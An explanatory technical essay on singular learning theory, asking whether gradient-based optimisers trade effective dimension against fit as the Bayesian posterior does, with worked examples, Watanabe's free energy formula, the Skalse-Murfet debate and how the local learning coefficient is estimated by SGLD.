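# Do gradient-based optimisers trade effective dimension against fit, as Bayesian inference does?

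## The question: do optimisers choose simpler solutions the way Bayesian inference does?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Bayesian inference instead gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and revises those probabilities as data arrive. In neural networks, it is known to favour simple solutions that fit only roughly when there are few data, and complex ones that fit well when there are many. Gradient descent computes no probabilities over weights, yet networks in training often move from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate, much as one would expect from Bayesian inference. It is an open question whether the two processes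 weigh simplicity against accuracy in the same way.

### Training a model with one weight

The smallest useful model predicts a number y from a number x by the rule y = wx, with a single weight w. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) presents even image classification as conceptually the same job as drawing a line or a cubic through points.

The loss measures how badly a given w fits. A common choice is half the squared error, averaged over the n examples. Suppose the inputs are scaled so that x² averages one, and the best-fitting weight is 0.1. Then the loss is L(w) = ½(w − 0.1)², plus a constant that no choice of w can remove. The gradient, or slope, of this loss is w − 0.1. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the slope from w. If the multiple is one half and w starts at zero, it goes to 0.05, then 0.075, then 0.0875, approaching 0.1.

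Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation than using all of them and makes the path jitter. Gradient flow is the idealised limit with infinitely small steps and no noise. Here it gives w(t) = 0.1(1 − e^(−t)), a smooth approach to the best fit. This formula does not depend on the number of examples, n, because the loss is an average.

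### Prior, posterior and marginal likelihood

A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w that describes which values are plausible before seeing any data. Let the prior be a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The likelihood of a weight is the probability of the observed data given that weight. If the noise in y also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−nL(w)). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, which is another bell curve. This time n matters a great deal, because the curve is about 0.1 wide after 100 examples and 0.01 wide after 10,000.

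The rescaling constant is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues define it as the probability of producing the dataset with weights drawn at random from the prior (*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, 2022). Statisticians use it to choose between models. MacKay approximates it as the likelihood of the best-fitting weight multiplied by an "Occam factor" (*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, 2003). In a one-weight model, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, so it is small when the weight has to be set precisely.

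Comparing the one-weight model with a model that has no weight and always predicts zero illustrates the two factors. Letting w vary cannot make the best fit worse. With 100 examples, the better fit multiplies the likelihood by about 1.6, but the Occam factor is about 1/10, so the odds favour the model without the weight by roughly six to one. With 1,000 examples and the same averages, the better fit multiplies the likelihood by almost 150 and the Occam factor is about 1/32, so the odds favour the model with the free weight by nearly five to one.

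In the textbook example, ten points lie almost on a straight line. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients and can pass through every point exactly, so comparing it with a straight line by best-fit likelihood alone would always favour the polynomial. But most settings of its coefficients produce curves nowhere near these points. MacKay explains that the probabilities a model assigns to all possible datasets must sum to one. A model that can produce many datasets must spread that probability thinly, so it assigns less to the dataset that occurred.

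MacKay works this out for the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits it, and so does a cubic rule with fractional coefficients. With plausible ranges for the numbers in each rule, the probability of the data is 0.0001 under the arithmetic family and 2.5 × 10⁻¹² under the cubic family. The odds therefore favour the arithmetic family by forty million to one, even with no prior bias against cubics.

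Bayesian inference penalises flexibility, which can differ from the number of weights. Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. With a prior that treated all frequencies alike, the evidence, or marginal likelihood, peaked at about six frequencies. With a prior that shrank the high frequencies, favouring smooth functions, the evidence rose and then stayed flat as they added more. A high marginal likelihood does not guarantee good predictions. Conversely, Lotfi and colleagues point out that a very diffuse prior can predict the first few data points badly and still lead to a posterior that predicts well.

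### Selection inside one network

The line and the polynomial are separate models, and someone has to propose both as candidates. In a large network, a single weight space already contains both simple and complex solutions.

Suppose a network has ten hidden units, each of which computes an intermediate quantity and passes it on through an outgoing weight. If that weight is zero, the unit is idle, and the weights that feed into it can take any values without changing the output. A setting with only one active unit therefore leaves many directions free, but it computes a crude function. Making all ten units active may fit the data far better, though small changes in almost any direction then worsen the fit. The effective dimension of a solution is the number of directions that matter for the fit, so here it differs between solutions even though the number of weights is fixed. Researchers call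 a solution with many free directions degenerate.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician gives a simplified example of such a landscape. Near the best solution, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten variables. Near a slightly worse solution, it looks like a sum of eight squares, so the other two variables can change without affecting the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of effective dimension used in most of this literature, is half the number of squares in such cases, so it is five for the first solution and four for the second.

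The posterior mass in each region depends on how well the region fits and on how much of its volume fits nearly that well. Each region therefore has its own marginal likelihood and competes with the others as if it were a separate model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls these regions "internal models" and describes Bayesian learning as selection between them as the dataset grows. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls the mechanism internal model selection. When the dataset size n is small, most of the mass sits on solutions with low complexity and possibly high loss. As n grows, the mass shifts to solutions with low loss and possibly high complexity, at a rate given by the free energy formula of singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning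 in models of this kind.

### Why anyone asks this about SGD

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its 9.78% accuracy on new images was chance level. With the true labels, and without weight decay or data augmentation, the same architecture also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on new images.

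So the network has enough capacity to memorise. Many of the weight settings that fit the true labels perfectly must be useless on new images, yet training did not find one of those. The limits of the architecture cannot explain this, since it can evidently represent noise. Something in the data, the starting weights, the shape of the weight space or the optimiser leads training to weights that work on new images.

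Singular learning theory explains how the Bayesian posterior trades effective dimension against fit, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds. Murfet says in the interview that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification yet. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the Bayesian trade-off as experimentally verified in small models, and its link to the stages of SGD training as a conjecture. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason to expect in advance that a local search would end up at degenerate solutions, but growing empirical evidence that it does.

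### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"SGD prefers simple solutions" can mean at least three things:

1. The ordering claim: during training, loss falls while effective dimension rises.
2. The tie-breaking claim: among solutions that fit equally well, the optimiser favours those of lower effective dimension.
3. The trade-off claim: the optimiser accepts worse fit for lower effective dimension, at a rate that shifts with the amount of data as it does for the posterior.

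Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress a distinction that separates the last two. Giving up some fit for simplicity differs from choosing among perfect fits, although both are called Occam's razor.

To test the ordering claim, we can record loss and effective dimension over a single training run. Drops in loss that coincide with rises in dimension support the claim, and Chen and colleagues saw such matching steps in a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A run in which dimension fell while the loss was still falling would count against it. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result under SGD with momentum, where a complexity measure called Riemannian Dimension dropped by orders of magnitude after an early transient. However, this measure differs from the LLC, and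 if the drop came after the loss had flattened, it would bear on tie-breaking instead. Even when the ordering claim holds, it is weak evidence about mechanism, because any procedure that starts from something crude and improves it by adding structure will produce the same curves.

Testing whether optimisers break ties in favour of more degenerate solutions requires comparing runs with equal loss. The claim gains support if repeated training from varied starting points keeps ending at the more degenerate of several equally good solutions, or if a network already at zero loss drifts towards more degenerate weights. It loses support if the endpoints show no such tendency, or if the starting weights alone explain them. Gradient flow cannot drift once it reaches a minimum, because the gradient there is zero, so any tie-breaking must happen while the loss is still falling.

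Zhang and colleagues show the well-known result that SGD in linear models ends at a solution with small weights. This is not evidence that SGD favours low effective dimension, because the perfect fits of a linear model form a flat set on which every point is equally degenerate. Larsson's more relevant analysis suggests that noise of equal strength in all directions pulls the weights along the zero-loss set towards its more degenerate parts, although Larsson leaves the full convergence proof open.

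The trade-off claim requires the most evidence, and a single training run cannot test it because the experimenter has to vary the amount of data. The claim would be supported if training settled at a simpler solution with higher loss below some number of examples, and moved to a better one above that number. The switch should also come at about the same number of examples as the posterior's. Training must be able to reach the better solution even when it settles at the simpler one, because a network stuck behind a barrier is not trading fit for simplicity. Chen and colleagues stress that Bayesian transitions and transitions during training have no necessary relation, since the two regions may lie far apart or have a barrier between them.

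It would count against the claim if training always continued to the best available fit, or switched after a fixed number of steps regardless of dataset size. The random-label experiment is evidence of the first kind. There are 10ⁿ ways to label n images with ten classes, and the probabilities any model assigns to these labellings must sum to one, so their average is 10⁻ⁿ, the same as for blind guessing. Flexibility therefore brings no average gain in marginal likelihood on random labels, yet SGD fitted them anyway. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that learning of this kind does not trade fit for simplicity. Their argument compares whole models and does not settle what a posterior within the same network would do. One of the networks, AlexNet, did fail to fit the random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay, but that is a penalty on large weights that the experimenters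 added.

### Ordering without a trade-off

A solvable network shows how far apart the first and third claims are. In a deep linear network each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Levine sets out a solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli in which, for suitably aligned starting weights, the training of such a network separates into independent patterns, or modes. If s is the strength of a mode in the data and u is the strength learned so far, gradient flow in a two-layer network whose layers start in balance obeys

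du/dt = 2u(s − u),

with time in suitable units. When u is close to zero it grows very slowly, because u itself multiplies the rate. Then it climbs steeply and levels off at s.

Suppose two modes, with strengths 1 and 0.1, both start at 0.001. The strong mode reaches half its strength at about t = 3.5 and the weak one at about t = 23. The loss, measured above its minimum, drops from about 0.5 to a long plateau at 0.005 and then to zero. Levine notes that the LLC has no settled definition at such a plateau, but the number of active modes is a fair stand-in for effective dimension. It rises from zero to one to two, so the ordering claim holds here.

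In the one-weight comparison above, Bayesian inference favoured leaving out an effect of strength 0.1 by six to one after 100 examples, but favoured including it by almost five to one after 1,000. Gradient flow follows the same path on both datasets if their averages are the same, so it learns the weak mode at t = 23 in each case. Stopping early does not make the choice depend on the number of examples. A run that ends at t = 10 leaves out the weak mode on both datasets, and a run that ends at t = 40 includes it on both.

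## How a Bayesian posterior trades effective dimension against fit

The region of weight space where the posterior concentrates depends on the number of examples, because the volume of weights that fit almost as well as a region's best weights shrinks as data accumulate and "almost as well" becomes a stricter standard. This volume shrinks faster around some solutions than around others, at a rate measured by the learning coefficient.

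### Counting the nearly optimal weights

The loss w₁² + w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, is bowl-shaped and has its only minimum at the origin. The loss a²b², over the same range, is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross along the two axes. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b has the second loss, up to a constant factor, when the correct output is always zero.

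In the bowl, the part of the square with a loss below 0.0001 is a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.0003. In the cross, it is the region where the product ab is within 0.01 of zero, which has an area of 0.22, some 700 times larger. If we tighten the tolerance a hundredfold, the bowl's area shrinks to a hundredth of its size, while the cross's shrinks only to about a seventh, or 0.032.

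For a tolerance ε, the two areas are πε and 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), where log is the natural logarithm. Levine gives the general rule. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, then the volume of weights within ε of the best loss behaves for small ε like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Volume here means prior probability. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so researchers interpret 2λ as an effective number of weights.

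Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to go from nearly optimal weights to weights with half the excess loss. This takes one bit in the bowl and approaches half a bit on the cross as the tolerance goes to zero. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the cross still takes only 0.41 bits, because the effect of the logarithmic factor fades slowly.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) explains two rules that cover many simple cases. If a loss is a sum of parts that depend on separate weights, its coefficient is the sum of theirs. If it is a product of such parts, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. A single squared weight has λ = ½, so the bowl has λ = ½ + ½ = 1 and the cross has λ = ½. For harder cases, a theorem by Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that turns any analytic loss, locally, into a product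 of powers. Finding that change by hand is feasible only for small models, so researchers estimate λ for large networks by sampling.

### From volume to the free energy formula

The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. If L(w) is the average loss on n examples and φ(w) is the prior, then

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits F exactly into the total training loss, averaged over the posterior, and the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which grows as the data narrow down the weights. So F contains a trade-off between fit and precision even without approximation.

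Take first a regular model with d weights, where the loss has a single best point w₀ and curves upwards in every direction around it. Replacing the loss near w₀ by a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix H turns the integral into a Gaussian one, with the value

exp(−nL(w₀)) φ(w₀) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H).

Only two factors depend on n. The free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, is therefore nL(w₀) + (d/2) log n plus a constant, so each weight adds ½ log n. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the posterior was about 0.1 wide after 100 examples, and minus the logarithm of 0.1 is 2.3, which equals ½ log 100. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, consists of these two terms without the constant. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) presents it alongside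 a version for singular models that replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ.

The quadratic approximation breaks down on the cross, where some directions have no curvature and det H is zero. Volume still works. Let K(w) be the excess of the loss over its minimum. The factor exp(−nK) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w₀)) times the volume of weights with K below 1/n, and putting ε = 1/n into the volume rule gives

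F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

This is Watanabe's free energy formula, in which O(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. With 10,000 examples, the terms after nL, leaving out O(1), add up to 9.2 for the bowl and 2.4 for the cross. The sketch skips the difficult part of the proof, which is handling how the loss on a finite dataset fluctuates around its long-run average. After the natural rescaling, these fluctuations take the undefined form 0/0 on the set of best weights. Watanabe uses Hironaka's coordinates to make them well defined.

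The formula also implies that a low λ is good for prediction. The average increase in free energy from one more example equals the average loss on predicting that example. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, a model that can represent the truth has an average excess prediction loss of about λ/n.

The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution and the weights to lie in a bounded region on which the loss is analytic. All the best weights must also make the same predictions, which they do automatically if the model is regular or can represent the truth exactly. Levine adds a variance condition, which requires that, near the best weights, the average squared log-likelihood ratio between truth and model is at most a fixed multiple of the average ratio.

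The trade-off also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians use because it does not depend on how one parameterises the model, is zero at singular points. Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 with this prior, so degenerate solutions lose their advantage.

### The odds between two solutions

The integral over a network's whole weight space is the sum of the integrals over its regions, and a region's posterior probability is its share of that sum. Each region therefore has its own free energy, with its own best loss and LLC. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the region with the lowest free energy dominates the sum, and the other regions' contributions are exponentially small.

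For a simple solution A and a complex solution B, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is the free energy of B minus that of A. Leaving out the smaller terms, this is

log odds = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

Suppose A has λ = 10, and B has λ = 15 but a loss 0.01 lower per example. The log odds in favour of A are then 5 log n − 0.01n.

| Examples | B's advantage in fit (0.01n) | A's advantage in dimension (5 log n) | Posterior odds |
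|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to one for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 3 × 10²³ to one for B |

The crossing point, near 4,170 examples, is the critical sample size, and the posterior's switch from A to B there is a Bayesian phase transition. The switch is abrupt on this scale, with odds of ten to one for A at about 3,900 examples and ten to one for B at about 4,430.

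The calculation treats the loss gap as fixed, but in real data it varies between examples. Suppose it has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Over 4,170 examples, the total gap then has a standard deviation of about 9. Near the switch, the log odds change by less than 0.01 per example on average, so the switch could easily come a thousand examples earlier or later in a given dataset.

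Without the smaller terms, Chen and colleagues show, the critical sample size satisfies

n / log n = (increase in λ) / (decrease in loss).

The switch point depends only on the ratio of the difference in λ to the difference in loss, which here is 500. If one solution has both the lower loss and the lower λ, the posterior prefers it at every sample size, again ignoring constants. When several switches follow one another, each must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. Suppose a third solution C has λ = 17 and a loss 0.001 below B's. The ratio from B to C is then 2,000, and the posterior switches to C at about 19,800 examples. If C's loss were instead 0.01 below B's, C would overtake A at about 2,775 examples, before B could. B would then not dominate at any sample size, even though its loss and λ both lie between those of A and C.

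### Equal fits and unequal fits

If A and B fit equally well, the loss term is zero and the odds in favour of A are n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A. The preference for the lower coefficient then grows without limit as n increases, but it can grow slowly. With a difference of ½, the odds are about 32 to one after 1,000 examples and 100 to one after 10,000.

Wang and Murfet study such a case in small transformers that learn to classify strings of brackets. A network can get every answer right on the training data either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by checking only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The posterior should favour whichever method has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet hypothesise that SGD does the same, and they see some support for this.

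The posterior keeps favouring the simpler solution only if the two solutions fit almost equally well. If the more complex solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example and its λ is higher by ½, the ratio of the λ difference to the loss difference is 500, as before, so the posterior again switches to the more complex solution at about 4,170 examples.

When two solutions fit unequally well, which one the posterior favours depends on the sample size n. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the dimension term only with log n, so for any fixed gap in loss, the posterior eventually favours the better fit. Below the critical sample size, though, it concentrates on the solution with lower effective dimension, even though that solution fits measurably worse. The trade-off claim about optimisers corresponds to this behaviour, whereas the tie-breaking claim corresponds to how the posterior behaves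 among solutions that fit equally well.

The posterior can also switch while n stays the same. Suppose B's whole advantage comes from a rare kind of example that makes up one in a hundred. With 3,000 examples, the posterior favours A. If the rare kind becomes twice as common and the coefficients don't change, B's advantage doubles to 0.02 and the posterior favours B. In general the coefficients change too, and Wang and Murfet use this to steer which solution the posterior favours. Changing the prior can have a similar effect. For example, a narrower bell curve around zero favours solutions with small weights.

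### Where the formula may fail

This formula is awkward to use for predicting a switch. It describes the limit of infinite data, where the posterior already concentrates on the solution with the lower loss, but the switch happens at a finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tension and treat the formula's accuracy in a given range of n as an experimental question.

Part of the problem is that constant terms in the free energy affect when the switch happens. With a bell-curve prior of standard deviation one, a solution's free energy includes half the squared length of its weight vector. If B's squared length exceeds A's by 10, that adds 5 to B's free energy and delays the switch from about 4,170 to about 4,730 examples. In a toy network whose solutions form polygons, Chen and colleagues find that including such constants moves one predicted switch from 327 examples to 380. They consider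 the analysis too sensitive to determine whether switches predicted at very few examples exist.

Assuming that the model can represent the truth causes no problem for the preference among exact fits. It is more of a problem for the trade-off, because the best weights in the simple region do not represent the truth if a better fit exists elsewhere. Chen and colleagues handle this by assuming the variance condition separately in each region. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) derives a score that matches the expansion of the free energy even when the model is singular and cannot represent the truth.

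Vaintrob makes a broader objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Networks have so many weights that the formula's error at finite n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in something like their number. The formula also requires the degeneracy to be exact. If we add a millionth of a² + b² to the cross-shaped loss, its minimum becomes a single point with λ = 1, the same as the bowl's. Yet the area where the loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum is still about 0.22, and this area scales like the bowl's only for tolerances well below 10⁻¹². At any realistic n, the posterior would therefore behave as if λ were about ½. The volume argument still holds, but only if we take the exponent at the scale of 1/n instead of in the limit.

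### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks predict well on new data. The theorems hold for any model that meets their conditions, regardless of how it maps weights to functions, and some of those models would generalise badly from small datasets. So the success of neural networks must depend on something the theorems leave out. In particular, a low LLC does not guarantee a simple function.

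Skalse illustrates this with a model that uses 15 weights to represent polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argues that, given one data point at (1, 1), the complicated solution x⁴ has more free directions around it than simpler curves through the same point, and therefore a lower learning coefficient.

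This example does not seem to work. If the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, each of its five coefficients contributes ½ to λ, whether its correct value is zero or not, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2. The constant function also has a higher multiplicity than x⁴ (11 against 7), which slightly favours it. But the general point is right, and the one-weight model f(x) = (1 − u²)x² shows that a more complicated function can be more degenerate than a simpler one. The model gives x² at u = 0, where the excess loss grows like u⁴ and λ = ¼, and the zero function at u = ±1, where λ = ½.

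Murfet replied that such models can certainly exist. The LLC measures how hard it is to refine nearly correct weights within a given model. It was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself, as Kolmogorov complexity does (the length of the shortest program that computes the function). Murfet then distinguished the question of how models with far more weights than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do. In Murfet's view, the theory is close to answering the first, subject to open questions about finite data and about SGD, but far from answering the second. Skalse answered that this was "basically exactly what my criticism of SLT is".

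After that, little technical disagreement remained. Murfet conceded that some readers had come to believe that the theory explained the success of neural networks, and that this was partly because of how its proponents had presented it. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* likewise points to a gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently offers.

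Other replies tried to connect degeneracy with simplicity in actual networks. One commenter considered a model with four hidden units and data from a network with three. The spare unit leaves some weights free, which lowers λ, whereas data that need all four units allow no such freedom. Skalse objected that this assumes small networks describe the world well, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Another commenter called the polynomial example unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same everywhere in weight space. In real networks, some symmetries exist only around certain solutions, and simpler functions tend to have more of them. Skalse agreed that low λ and simplicity almost certainly go together in neural networks, but maintained that this is an additional fact about networks that does not follow from the theorems.

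Skalse also questions whether the posterior concentrates at the most degenerate points, such as the centre of the cross. With a uniform prior, we can check this by measuring how much of the nearly optimal area lies in the central square where both weights are within 0.1 of zero. The share is 18% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to about 10,000 examples, and reaches 69% only at a tolerance of 10⁻¹². So the posterior does concentrate at the centre, as the theory predicts, but far too slowly to matter in practice for this loss.

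None of this removes the posterior's trade-off between λ and fit. What Skalse's argument rules out is treating a low λ as proof of a simple function. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a partial link between the two notions. The Solomonoff distribution assigns a probability to any string of data by adding up all the programs that produce it, with shorter programs counting for more. Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that draws weights from a model's prior, more and more precisely as it goes along, and generates data from them. It reproduces the model's marginal likelihood to within a factor of about five, however long the data. It follows that minus the logarithm of the Solomonoff probability is at most

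nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where the constant includes the length of the model's own description. A model with a short description, a good fit and a low λ therefore guarantees that the data have a short code. The bound runs in one direction only, so data with a short code can still have a high λ in a badly chosen model, and Skalse's examples remain possible.

Skalse, the critic, thinks gradient descent is similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice that modelling networks as Bayesian learners is not a serious flaw. Murfet thinks the two probably differ more than Skalse does.

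## How effective dimension is measured in a trained network

Testing any of the three claims about optimisers requires measuring the effective dimension of trained weights. The usual tool is the LLC estimator from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). It measures how much the loss rises, on average, when random noise perturbs the trained weights.

### Estimating λ from the average rise in loss

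The LLC describes how fast a volume shrinks, and volumes in a million dimensions are hard to measure. An average loss is much easier to measure and contains the same information. Suppose that the volume of weights with an excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ. Draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβK), where K is the excess loss and β is a constant. The average of K is then

∫ ε · ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε) dε = λ / nβ,

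so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. In an ordinary bowl, each direction contributes ½. A direction in which the loss grows like the fourth power contributes ¼, and a direction that does not affect the loss contributes nothing.

The constant β is called the inverse temperature. Setting it to one gives the ordinary posterior, and other values give a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less. The procedure has five steps:

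1. Fix the trained weights w* and compute their loss L(w*).
2. Add a spring term that penalises distance from w*, so that the sampler stays nearby. The distribution to sample from is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²), where γ is the strength of the spring.
3. Starting at w*, draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step adds (η/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] to the weights, with the gradient taken on a small batch, plus random noise of variance η.
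4. Discard the early samples and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The estimate is therefore

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L(w) − L(w*)].

SGLD is only a measuring device here, and whether SGD itself behaves like it is a separate matter.

At inverse temperature β, the total loss on n examples averages about nL(w*) + λ/β. The usual choice, β = 1/log n, makes this nL(w*) + λ log n, which matches the first two terms of the free energy. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an LLC of λ = 1,000 corresponds to an average rise in loss per example of 0.014. Lau and colleagues obtained LLCs of around 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million weights trained on handwritten digits.

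### Settings that affect the answer

The step size η matters most. If it is too small, the samples have not spread out by the end of the run and the estimate is too low, while too large a step makes the estimate too high or causes the run to break down numerically. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss is completely flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on large networks, they ran 50,000 steps and kept only the last 10%.

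*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the spring must let the sampler explore the whole minimum without reaching its neighbours. The spring also biases the result. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · h/(h + γ/nβ) instead of ½. On the cross-shaped loss a²b² from the previous section, where λ is ½, even a perfect sampler with 10,000 examples would return 0.39 for γ = 1, 0.29 for γ = 10 and 0.06 for γ = 100. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the spring leaves the underlying coefficient unchanged for suitable γ.

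Researchers also depart from β = 1/log n. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, set nβ to 30, although n/log n would be about 8 million for their 154 million training sequences. They looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed constant, and chose the largest nβ for which they found such a range. Their samples therefore have far higher losses than samples from the posterior would, and the estimates describe the loss landscape at that coarser scale. In 22 of the 25 network snapshots they checked, the average loss changed by less than 2% between the start and the end of the sampling run. A stricter standard test suggested that most runs had not converged, but they think the test is too sensitive.

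### Checks against exact values

Deep linear networks provide the main check on estimates of the learning coefficient, because Aoyagi derived an exact formula for its value in these networks. Lau and colleagues randomly generated over 500 of them, with between about a thousand and 100 million weights. The estimates closely matched the formula across this range, including at minima found by SGD.

However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the best weights, and others can have higher ones. For example, if a network has two layers, each a 2×2 matrix, and the correct output is always zero, the LLC is 3/2 when both matrices are zero. When the first matrix is the identity and the second is zero, the network computes the same function, but the LLC is 2 because any change to the second matrix now changes the output. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) therefore constructs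 weights whose own LLC can be calculated exactly.

In tests, plain SGLD's estimates of effective dimension were accurate at ordinary weights but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks with about 10 million weights, its average error was close to zero only at step sizes where many runs broke down. Variants that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks more reliably, but their estimates were too high at ordinary weights. No theorem explains why any of these samplers work as well as they do. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, but the gradients of deep linear networks with two or more layers grow faster than that.

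Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, found larger errors in SGLD estimates. They calculated exact LLCs for networks whose weights all depend on two numbers and whose activations raise their input to a power. For one layer, the exact value is 0.75 and SGLD gave 0.677. For five layers with squaring activations, the exact value is 0.024 and SGLD gave 0.006, which is 75% too low. Every estimate was too low, and the error tended to grow with depth. They used the same sampler settings throughout, so tuning them might have reduced the errors.

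These errors matter more for the trade-off claim than for the ordering claim, because the ordering claim depends only on the direction of change. In the previous section's example, the simple solution had λ = 10, the complex one had λ = 15, and the posterior switched from the simple solution to the complex one at about 4,170 examples. If SGLD estimated λ as 8 for the simple solution and correctly as 15 for the complex one, the predicted switch would move to about 6,100 examples. An optimiser that behaved exactly like the posterior would then appear to switch about 1,900 examples too early.

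For most non-linear networks there is no exact value to compare estimates with, but theorems can rule out some estimates. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the LLC at a local minimum is at least half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so each curved direction contributes at least ½. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer.

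Kurumadani compares the rule to shopping on a budget. One example is a network with one input, three hidden units with the S-shaped activation tanh, and one output, where the correct output is always zero. The network's output is a sum of terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on, which cost 1, 3, 5 and so on. The three input weights provide a budget of 3, which buys the first term and two thirds of the second. So 2λ is at most 5/3, although the network has six weights. The bound agrees with the known exact values for networks with a single input, but it can be too high for those with two or more.

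### Negative and unstable estimates

An LLC is always positive, but the estimator returns a negative number whenever the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*. This can happen because training has not reached a minimum, or because the sampler has moved to a lower one nearby. A stronger spring or a shorter run prevents such moves, but also hides some of the geometry the estimator is supposed to measure. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand in their experiments on image networks, and report that these were rare.

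Sampler settings that work for one network can fail for another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 117 ± 2 for a small network with the sampler calibrated for it, and 157 ± 57 with settings taken from a network with a different activation function. For a single dead hidden unit, one that no longer affects the output, the estimate was negative under every setting.

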